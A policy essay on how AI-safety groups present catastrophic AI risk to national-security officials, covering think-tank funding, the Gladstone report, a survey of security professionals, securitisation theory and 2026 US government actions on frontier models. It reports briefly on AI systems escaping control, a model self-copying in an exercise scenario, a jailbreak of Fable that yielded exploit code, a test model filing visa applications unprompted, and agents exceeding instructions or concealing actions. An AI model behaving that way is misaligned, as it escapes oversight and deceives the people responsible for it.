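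The conflict-of-interest charge is harder to dismiss. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, and he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity only in 2025. Nobody has shown that he or his foundation told a fellow what to write. But a funder already affects which problems an office notices by paying for experts on AI and biosecurity rather than, say, AI and policing. Companies do the same thing with far more money. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

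The groups lost some of their standing with Republicans because of the reports. Cruz demanded that RAND, which had helped a Democratic administration a great deal, identify everyone who had worked on the order, and he linked its AI research to what he called a censorship campaign. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies, a mistake that Moskovitz's investment made easier to believe.

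### A report that the government ordered

Gladstone AI, a four-person company founded to brief officials on AI safety, had already briefed officials at the Department of Homeland Security. In a Gladstone press release, a former senior adviser at the department credited the company with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT appeared. In autumn 2022, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation hired the company to study the risks of advanced AI, for $250,000 according to VentureBeat.

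The work took thirteen months. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, security experts and staff at AI companies. Gladstone dated the plan 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later. In the plan, Harris and colleagues proposed that the government first set temporary safeguards and control the supply of AI hardware, then use the time gained to build its own expertise. Congress would later create a licensing agency, and diplomats would extend the rules to other countries.

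They borrowed heavily from arms control. One of their central ideas is the "breakout timeline", a term nuclear specialists use for the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, it means the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system that matched the best in existence. In the plan's example, regulators keep that time at 18 months or more for a model like GPT-4, even in the worst case. A former arms-control official would understand at once why a longer breakout time is safer, since it gives governments more warning.

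The plan carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department, but headlines gave the department's name more prominence. TIME accurately described the report as "Government-Commissioned" in *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. That description was very useful to Gladstone because an official can bring a government-commissioned report to a meeting without seeming to have been taken in by an activist's pamphlet.

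Critics on social media complained that Gladstone's interviews were unscientific, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, endorsed one such post. The complaint is fair if anyone treats the 200 conversations as a poll, because Gladstone did not choose people at random. They are better evidence that the company consulted widely. Co-author Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had wanted a neutral source of technical analysis and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding. Another co-author, Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, had left the company and, on the day the report came out, launched a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety. Harris said Gladstone had no part in the timing, but the launch probably made the report look less neutral.

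Congress has not created the licensing agency. Harris and Harris's first plan was about restraining private companies, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) covers what the United States would need if it built superintelligence as a national project. Its topics include spies, data centres, export controls, the chain of command and how to control the AI itself.

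### Putting loss of control in the language of deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. They wrote for people who already knew the theory of nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

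Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of nuclear deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If the United States rushed to build superintelligence, it might lose control of the system, which would endanger China along with everyone else, or keep control, which could leave China at America's mercy. Either way, China has a reason to wreck the project, perhaps by hacking a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing a data centre. American leaders who expect this will hold back, and Chinese leaders will do so for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the two countries are already in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on clear warnings, building data centres far from cities and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them.

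The argument depends on China being able to detect a dangerous project in time and stop it without starting a war. But it has a great advantage with a security audience, who can accept it without trusting China or giving up pursuit of the national interest. An adviser who thinks loss of control is far-fetched may still accept that a rival would sabotage an attempt at AI dominance.

The paper does not soften the danger of losing control of AI. It describes a hypothetical AI that does research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if all those copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. If people began such a process at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default", according to the paper. But it discusses this only after hostile states and terrorists, and it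 rejects a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities a pause would forbid and because no one could verify that rivals had stopped. The chip tracking in MIRI's draft treaty is partly a response to that verification problem.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying organisation linked to Hendrycks's centre, turned the paper's ideas into policy requests. The fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the fund organised its reply around the paper's three headings (*CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*). Under "nonproliferation" it asked for devices that verify the location of advanced chips. Under "deterrence" it asked for better intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber weapons and stronger reporting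 by American developers. "Competitiveness" covered chip factories, visas for skilled workers and a secure supply of drones. The fund also suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute could concentrate on enforcing export controls.

CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* lists the fund's standing priorities as American chip manufacturing, "compute security", preventing malicious use, and American leadership of international cooperation. None of them mentions loss of control. Whistleblower protection appears under malicious use, as a way to learn of security threats, but it would also protect an employee who reported that a company was losing control of its own model. A registry of advanced chips would help catch smugglers, and would also help a government find the computers running a dangerous system if it ever needed to.

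CAIS Action Fund's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act* bases its case entirely on China. The fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips there in 2024, worth $5–7 billion, and thanks three Republicans and two Democrats for advancing the bill. On its home page, the fund describes its mission as maintaining American leadership and guarding against security threats, but it asks donors for money to reduce "global-scale risk from artificial intelligence". The fund also signed the September letter to the Senate, which mentioned existential risk.

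Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers a useful test of whether this approach is honest. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* encourages groups to find proposals that reduce AI risk and also serve goals politicians already have, but only if the proposals really do serve those goals. The Chip Security Act passes this test, because checking where chips are would plainly help against smuggling. Drones are harder to justify as AI safety, though a supporter of the deterrence argument could try. A separate and more serious worry is that the security language could encourage the race that the groups fear.

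### Exercises and former officials

Security officials often prepare for a crisis with a tabletop exercise, in which they play themselves or a foreign government while an organiser announces events. In an exercise about AI, the organiser might say that a company has found copies of its model running on computers it doesn't own. The players must decide who may order a data centre to shut down, whom to call in Beijing and what to tell the public. If they discover that nobody in the room knows who has the authority, that is likely to persuade them more than a briefing would. But because the organiser writes the scenario, they can make almost any policy look necessary.

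Harris and colleagues wanted the government to make the preparations that such exercises test. They recommended training officials, writing contingency plans for particular scenarios and agreeing on "indications and warnings", an intelligence term for signs that an attack may be coming. MIRI's critics had found such signs missing from its forecasts.

Former officials can also speak in public when serving ones won't. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports it. FLI gathered prominent names before inviting everyone else to sign. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time FLI published *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

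The signatories with security backgrounds included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. They signed alongside Steve Bannon, a Trump ally. Fortune (2025) cited Mullen and Bannon in its coverage of the launch to show how varied the policy and security signatories were. A senator can dismiss either Bannon or Rice as a partisan but can't easily dismiss both, and Mullen is even harder to identify with a party.

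The list also shows how small this circle is. The former arms-control official Jon Wolfsthal signed a few weeks after MIRI published his praise for its book. Beall, who also signed, had already helped write the Gladstone report and started a super PAC. An aide who finds the same warning in a report, a book and an open letter may be getting it from only two or three people.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) quotes a comment from Wolfsthal that is more conditional than his praise for the book. He writes that a technology as smart and as lethal as humanity must not be unleashed until its developers know it cannot escape human control, a position that a supporter of strict licensing could fully accept.

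FLI had also published an open letter in 2023, asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The Decoder judged that the letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace. The 2025 statement had signatories with better security credentials and made a much larger demand. Because its signatories were self-selected, they are a poor guide to what most security professionals believe. IST has tried to find that out with a survey.

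## What do national-security professionals think about AI risk?

IST wanted to ask national-security professionals Arthur Compton's question about AI, namely how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for its benefits. It started the project in October 2025 with money from FLI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts for numerical forecasts, helped with the questions and the analysis. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues report how 111 people answered about 70 questions.

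### Who answered

IST invited 350 people, starting with its own professional contacts and adding names that respondents suggested. 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and each could claim $150. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online. IST kept the answers confidential and published only totals and some unsigned quotations.

Most respondents (87%) were serving or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors at the National Security Council. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Defense Department, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Outsiders rarely learn what these officials think in private. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the report, said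 her institute had found them very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

However, 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. They are mostly security people who already know a lot about AI, so MIRI can't infer from their answers how a typical general or arms-control negotiator would react to its arguments. The people who ignored the invitation may also find the subject less pressing than those who spent 30 to 50 minutes taking part.

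### Misuse, AGI and loss of control

When IST asked for the top three threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, the option closest to what safety groups fear most, tied for third with 39%.

Respondents also expected rapid progress. IST asked when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median best guess was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people said it would never come.

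Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate beyond human control within ten years. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreported the median as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control in that time, which doesn't fit a median of one in three. The headline of DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance...* (2026) is safer, because 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

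It is also unclear how severe a loss of control respondents had in mind. IST's press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention only AI that operates outside human control, which could include an agent that escaped a test environment for a few hours.

Far fewer respondents expected mass death. IST defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. About a quarter put the chance at 10% or more. Most thought AI had less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction within fifty years.

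Suppose an adviser gives a 33% chance of losing control of AI within ten years and a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050. Even if every such catastrophe came from a loss of control, the adviser must think that a loss of control has at most a 15% chance (0.05 ÷ 0.33) of killing that many people by 2050. The figure is probably lower, because someone who worries mainly about misuse would also count catastrophes caused by terrorists and hostile states. Unlike MIRI, many of these respondents seem to think people would survive a loss of control.

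### How much risk would they accept?

Respondents to IST's survey disagreed about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, said less than 1%, but 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

IST then compared each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the risk. Its press release opened with the result that 61% put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate. But only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, so the 61% amounts to about 34 people out of 111. Because they chose from ranges instead of giving exact figures, some of the comparisons are also imprecise. Of the 56, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. The 16% who make up the rest of the 61% chose the same range for both, so their estimates could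 be slightly above or below their limits. Even if IST had drawn the 56 at random, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, and the true share could be just under half.

Someone who finds the risk too high may still not want to slow down. When IST asked how to balance the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. An adviser may consider the danger intolerable and still think the United States can't reduce it by slowing down while China carries on. One respondent complained that "leadership has focused too much on the risk". But only 10% wanted to prioritise highly autonomous, general-purpose AI, which is roughly what a company aiming at superintelligence is trying to build.

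### Why don't they say so in public?

IST wrote in its press release that respondents, answering anonymously, strongly agreed on the need for mandatory regulation, but that this had not led to broad public calls for it. The claim of strong agreement is somewhat overstated. It seems to rest on a question about cyber risks that only 42 people answered, mostly cybersecurity specialists. Of these, 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard, but they disagreed about which: 36% chose a mix of federal baselines and sector-specific rules, 31% wanted standards for each sector, and only 26%, or about eleven people, chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

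This disagreement may explain some of the silence. IST's 93% combines the supporters of three different approaches, but the signers of a public letter would have to back one of them, and none attracted more than 36%.

Serving officials also have their jobs to consider. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Defense Department employee who publicly demanded binding rules would contradict the department. If job concerns are the main obstacle, former officials should speak more freely than serving ones, as Admiral Mullen and Susan Rice did when they signed FLI's statement. In May 2026 Dean Ball and a co-author, who had worked on AI policy under presidents of different parties, warned in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly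 Enough* that the country lacked a strong plan for AI's dangers.

A lack of technical confidence is probably a factor too. Several respondents said that the government has too few experts and relies on AI companies to explain what their products can do. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted the resulting fear of regulatory capture, in which companies control the rules meant for them. An official who can't check a company's claims may worry privately but hesitate to dispute them at a hearing.

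Safety groups can share these results with officials who assume that colleagues would laugh at talk of losing control of AI. Those officials may speak up more readily after learning that 87% of these respondents gave loss of control at least a 10% chance.

### The funder and the timing

FLI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it had an interest in alarming results. IST's policy is that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the published figures suggests that FLI distorted them. If it had, it would probably not have let IST publish that most respondents put the probability of extinction below 1%. However, the report lists Brian Abeyta, apparently the former White House official who had joined MIRI, among IST's contributors.

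FLI and IST could still have affected who chose to take part. IST named the project the *AI Risk Barometer* and opened its web page with the statement that AI "is advancing faster than our ability to govern it". People who thought the danger was exaggerated might well have declined. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. They also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which can favour options near the top.

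The results might be more alarming if IST ran the survey now. It stopped collecting answers on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Tkeshelashvili was sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the answers. That seems likely, but the incidents may have made some officials more worried about losing control while convincing others that a company can clean up after a loss of control. IST would have to ask the same people again to find out.

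### What other surveys add

At almost the same time, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, surveyed its members and people at partner institutes abroad. It received 362 responses, some incomplete. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI. Similarly, when IST asked its respondents about the biggest gaps in America's defences against AI threats, 59% named the speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks.

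More than 70% of CFR's respondents thought a serious AI accident would push countries towards common rules, but only 44% thought the same of protests against AI. Its sample was older than IST's and included a smaller share of government officials. Of the CFR respondents who gave their details, 41% were at least 65 and only 12% worked in a national government.

Experts who expect AGI soon aren't always afraid of it. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) describes a survey of 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries, which the Atlantic Council think tank ran in November and December 2025. Of the respondents, 58% expected AGI by 2036, yet 56% expected AI to have a good effect on world affairs over the decade and only 32% expected a bad one. Safety groups therefore can't assume that an adviser who expects AGI soon will be inclined to support a moratorium.

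Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied a narrower question: what makes military officers trust AI for strategic decisions. In an October 2023 conjoint experiment, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges judged descriptions whose features varied at random. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Officers who think this way may be open to arguments for testing and human supervision, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

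There is less evidence about the aides who draft legislation. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 57% of the House and Senate staff surveyed wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI. This is relevant to the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws, but it is little evidence of whether aides fear a catastrophe.

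### What still needs arguing

Security specialists already expect hostile states and criminals to misuse AI, so safety groups have little need to persuade them. In a separate yearly survey about possible conflicts, CFR's experts also warned of a disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure. Safety groups also have little left to argue for on nuclear weapons, since 96% of IST's respondents said that humans must make any decision to use them.

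People can agree that a danger exists without treating it as a priority. In IST's survey, 87% thought AI could work out sensitive information from public data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats.

Campaigners often argue that AI could escape human control, but someone who already puts the chance of that at one in three learns little from hearing it. MIRI would instead have to explain why people couldn't regain control afterwards, and why so many would die. It might also do better to describe what a system could do than to talk about AGI or superintelligence, because several respondents distrusted those terms and suspected companies of using them to attract investment.

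National-security professionals would be even harder to persuade to support a worldwide halt. Respondents rated international coordination the least effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, with 44% expecting it to work well, compared with roughly three quarters for testing and evaluating models. However, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Some of the others doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements, an objection that MIRI's proposals for tracking chips address.

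Preparing for an emergency looks like an easier request. Respondents were evenly divided over whether reliable warning signs would appear before AGI, and many pointed out that the government has no process for acting on one. A safety group that offered contingency plans, or the preparatory part of MIRI's off-switch, would meet a need these specialists identified themselves.

According to Mauro, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, recommended similar practical steps at the launch: better cyber defences for poorly funded water and power systems, detailed talks with China, and a search for what the executive branch could do with its existing powers. FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence was not among them.

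## What does the security framing cost?

Security framing means presenting AI risk as a threat to the nation, comparable to weapons, a cyberattack or a hostile state. It suits the officials in IST's survey, who already worry about adversaries misusing AI. ControlAI also uses it when briefing legislators. But an official who accepts that AI is a security problem will probably hand it to security agencies, which have their own laws and habits of secrecy.

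Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with enough standing to be heard declares a threat existential, meaning it endangers the survival of something valuable, usually a state or a people. The speaker then asks to set aside the normal rules, perhaps by acting in secret or without consulting the legislature. If the audience agrees, leaders can take exceptional measures that people would otherwise have resisted, and the issue moves out of open debate.

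The theory can't establish whether a threat is real. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, governments should take exceptional measures, and a worldwide halt would be one. Buzan and his co-authors accepted that governments sometimes have no alternative to securitisation, but they saw it as a failure of ordinary politics and generally wanted to return issues to public debate.

They also observed that appeals on behalf of a nation tend to work better than appeals on behalf of humanity, which has no army and little sense of "us". This may be why some safety groups talk about American security when they are worried about everyone. But this framing can make losing to China look as dangerous as losing control of AI, because it treats the nation's survival as the goal.

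### Racing China

An official who learns that superintelligence could decide the fate of nations may conclude that the United States should build it first. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that even talking about an AI race could do harm, because it makes cutting corners on safety and refusing to cooperate seem reasonable.

President Trump is both worried about AI and eager to win. When he announced his Super Intelligence Force, he said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). His June 2026 executive order on AI security, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by attributing America's lead partly to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules.

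However, the race would have started without safety groups. AI companies were already competing for customers and investors, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China before ChatGPT appeared. Security fears can also slow American companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models over hacking fears, and then asked OpenAI to limit a release. For at least a few weeks, officials worried more about what a model could do than about falling behind. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment from a geopolitical intelligence company, warned that such interventions could let Chinese rivals win.

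The objection is strongest against arguments that mention only China, such as the CAIS Action Fund's case for the Chip Security Act. An official could accept that whole case and still have no reason to slow an American lab. *Superintelligence Strategy* does give a reason, because it predicts that a rival would sabotage any attempt at dominance. Safety groups probably added little to a race that others had strong motives to run, but groups that describe AI development as a race may find it harder to argue for stopping.

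### Misuse without misalignment

Some people who work on AI policy complain that American officials have learned to fear AI-made bioweapons without hearing a clear argument about misalignment. The two risks need different remedies. To prevent misuse, a company can screen its customers, filter dangerous requests and protect its models from theft. None of that helps much if the model is working against the people who run it. An official who has heard only about misuse might think a powerful model is safe as long as only the Pentagon can use it.

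The June order fits the complaint, because it has the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of new models to decide which ones the government should see before release. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath describes the procedure in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026). A model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking could escape the designation. The most capable models tend to be good at hacking too, so the test may catch most of the models that warrant review. But officials would learn from it what a model can do and very little about whether it follows instructions.

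Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expected a similar division of interests when he wrote *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* for the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. He thought AI companies, left to themselves, would measure their systems' controllability, alignment, ability to improve themselves, and cyber and biological skills. The national-security community, he thought, would probably focus on whether a model could produce classified insights.

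IST's respondents are a partial exception, since they took loss of control seriously as well as misuse. But most already worked on AI, so they had probably heard the argument before.

Blunter language might not fix the problem. A senator told that AI could kill everyone, but not how, may picture a terrorist with a virus. Some advocates therefore prefer to begin with a national-security emergency and then explain how an AI system could cause one by itself. This approach is defensible if they get to the explanation, but they may run out of time in a ten-minute meeting.

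The British government's experience suggests that misalignment research can continue under a security label. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work would not change.

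For groups worried about catastrophe, Kyle was mostly right. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and in 2026 it helped test the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models before launch. But the groups lost a common cause with people who study discrimination by AI systems, who now had less reason to defend the institute. The institute also gained no legal power to demand access to models when it was renamed.

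Safety groups probably did not cause the change. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, and Politico described Britain in its headline as dancing to Vance's tune. The government also wanted AI to bring economic growth, and said so in the title of its press release.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" without adding "security". He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet the work he kept was largely about security, including tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and assessments of foreign AI.

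CAISI remained useful to safety groups. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test models before release since 2024, and that many other leading labs had since agreed to do so. The tests remained voluntary. Security framing plausibly helped CAISI survive under a president who had rescinded the rest of Biden's AI order, but AI companies also wanted to keep it.

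### Nineteen days without Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an order in response, then abruptly postponed the signing in late May. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

Under the order, the NSA's process for choosing models is classified. Companies are expected to give the government 30 days' access to a chosen model before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom they select with officials. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days. Heath points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a date by which everyone else gets the model. The order states that nothing in the section creates a mandatory licensing requirement.

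Ten days later the government went much further, sending Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. The letter included no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

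The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

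The episode looks very much like securitisation. Officials named a threat, kept the details private and took an exceptional measure without a hearing or a vote. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, examined the controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Just Security introduced his analysis with the word "unprecedented". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called the ban chaotic.

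Export-control law also treats people differently by nationality. That makes sense when the danger is a foreign spy, but an American engineer is no safer than a Canadian one from a model that no longer follows instructions. A safety group that relies on security law may therefore get rules that have real legal force but address the wrong danger.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a general launch. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme was now voluntary "in name only". Without public rules, he wrote, a president could give one party's committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other's. The James Madison Institute, which usually has little in common with Conner's left-leaning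 think tank, had warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking test, companies could train their models to pass it, and attackers could learn what to try. Speed also matters, because a dangerous model may spread long before Congress finishes a bill. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and thinks its action over Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for a similar power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by law.

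So safety groups got less than it might seem. Many had asked for a government that could stop a dangerous model, and this one stopped a model within hours. But officials had no published threshold for deciding which models were dangerous, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary". Anthropic did promise the government earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for testing them. These concessions were useful, but Anthropic could withdraw them.

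Safety groups also weren't the main cause. The order followed a demonstration of what Mythos could do, and the directive followed Amazon's report. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since the winter, so Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company. Heath saw the order as typical of an administration that prefers executive discretion and private deals to ordinary rulemaking. Trump would probably have governed AI this way whatever the groups had said. At most, they can be blamed for helping to make security the natural justification.

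### The task force

The Super Intelligence Force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

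Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Kupor came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests heavily in AI. They are not quite the national-security advisers MIRI had in mind. Moving an issue into a security office doesn't guarantee that people with long experience of rare disasters will handle it.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The first two are familiar. The third could cover loss of control if the advisers interpret it that way.

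Michael is to build a system through which labs warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, Stan reported. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The incident was small, but it involved an AI system acting by itself, which safety groups had wanted officials to think about.

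A safety group that had argued for government control could end up asking for a seat on an industry body, because the companies may write most of the rules. In September the heads of six of them signed a White House accord promising internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Nguyen expected Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation like the one that polices American stockbrokers, which Clayton had overseen as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen also warned that nobody would trust six companies to define safety for themselves, and wanted public-interest groups to have a formal role.

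Congress has mostly encouraged the task force to concentrate on cyber defence. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) on 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged Clayton to launch a national effort to use AI to find and fix software flaws. They cited newly discovered flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and reports from banks about unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. They also asked for standards to deal with agents that exceed their instructions or conceal what they have done. Safety researchers would recognise both behaviours as symptoms of misalignment, though the senators don't use that word.

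By early December, safety groups had gained a reporting channel and a possible hearing on model control, but none of the binding standards they had requested in September. The summer's incidents probably contributed more to this outcome than anyone's wording did, though the security framing may have mattered more to the choice of chairman.

### Lower standards for military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, accuse AI labs and safety groups of doing deeper damage by weakening the standards that keep weapons and power stations safe.

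Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr argued that experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then work out whether a reactor met the limit.

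No government has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have filled the gap themselves, using fear of China and of extinction to justify the armed forces adopting AI quickly. In doing so, the technologists have changed the meaning of safety terms. To an engineer, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI companies have used the term for much looser claims, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying what probability of one would be acceptable.

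Engineers often do give one. They grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 (highest) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A filter that stops 99% of attacks, roughly the rate Anthropic reported for the Amazon technique, would fall on the border between the two lowest levels. This comparison is generous to the filter, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

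Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing models in general instead of for a specific job. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type. But the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence, relied on broad tests of capability. A unit for "rapid" experimentation then replaced it. Khlaaf and Myers West class the British institute's approach as general testing too.

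They argue that the change in language also had a political effect. Once people associated "safety" with speculation about rogue machines, Vance could dismiss it as hand-wringing and call for "reliable power plants" in the same passage, even though safety engineers work to make power plants reliable.

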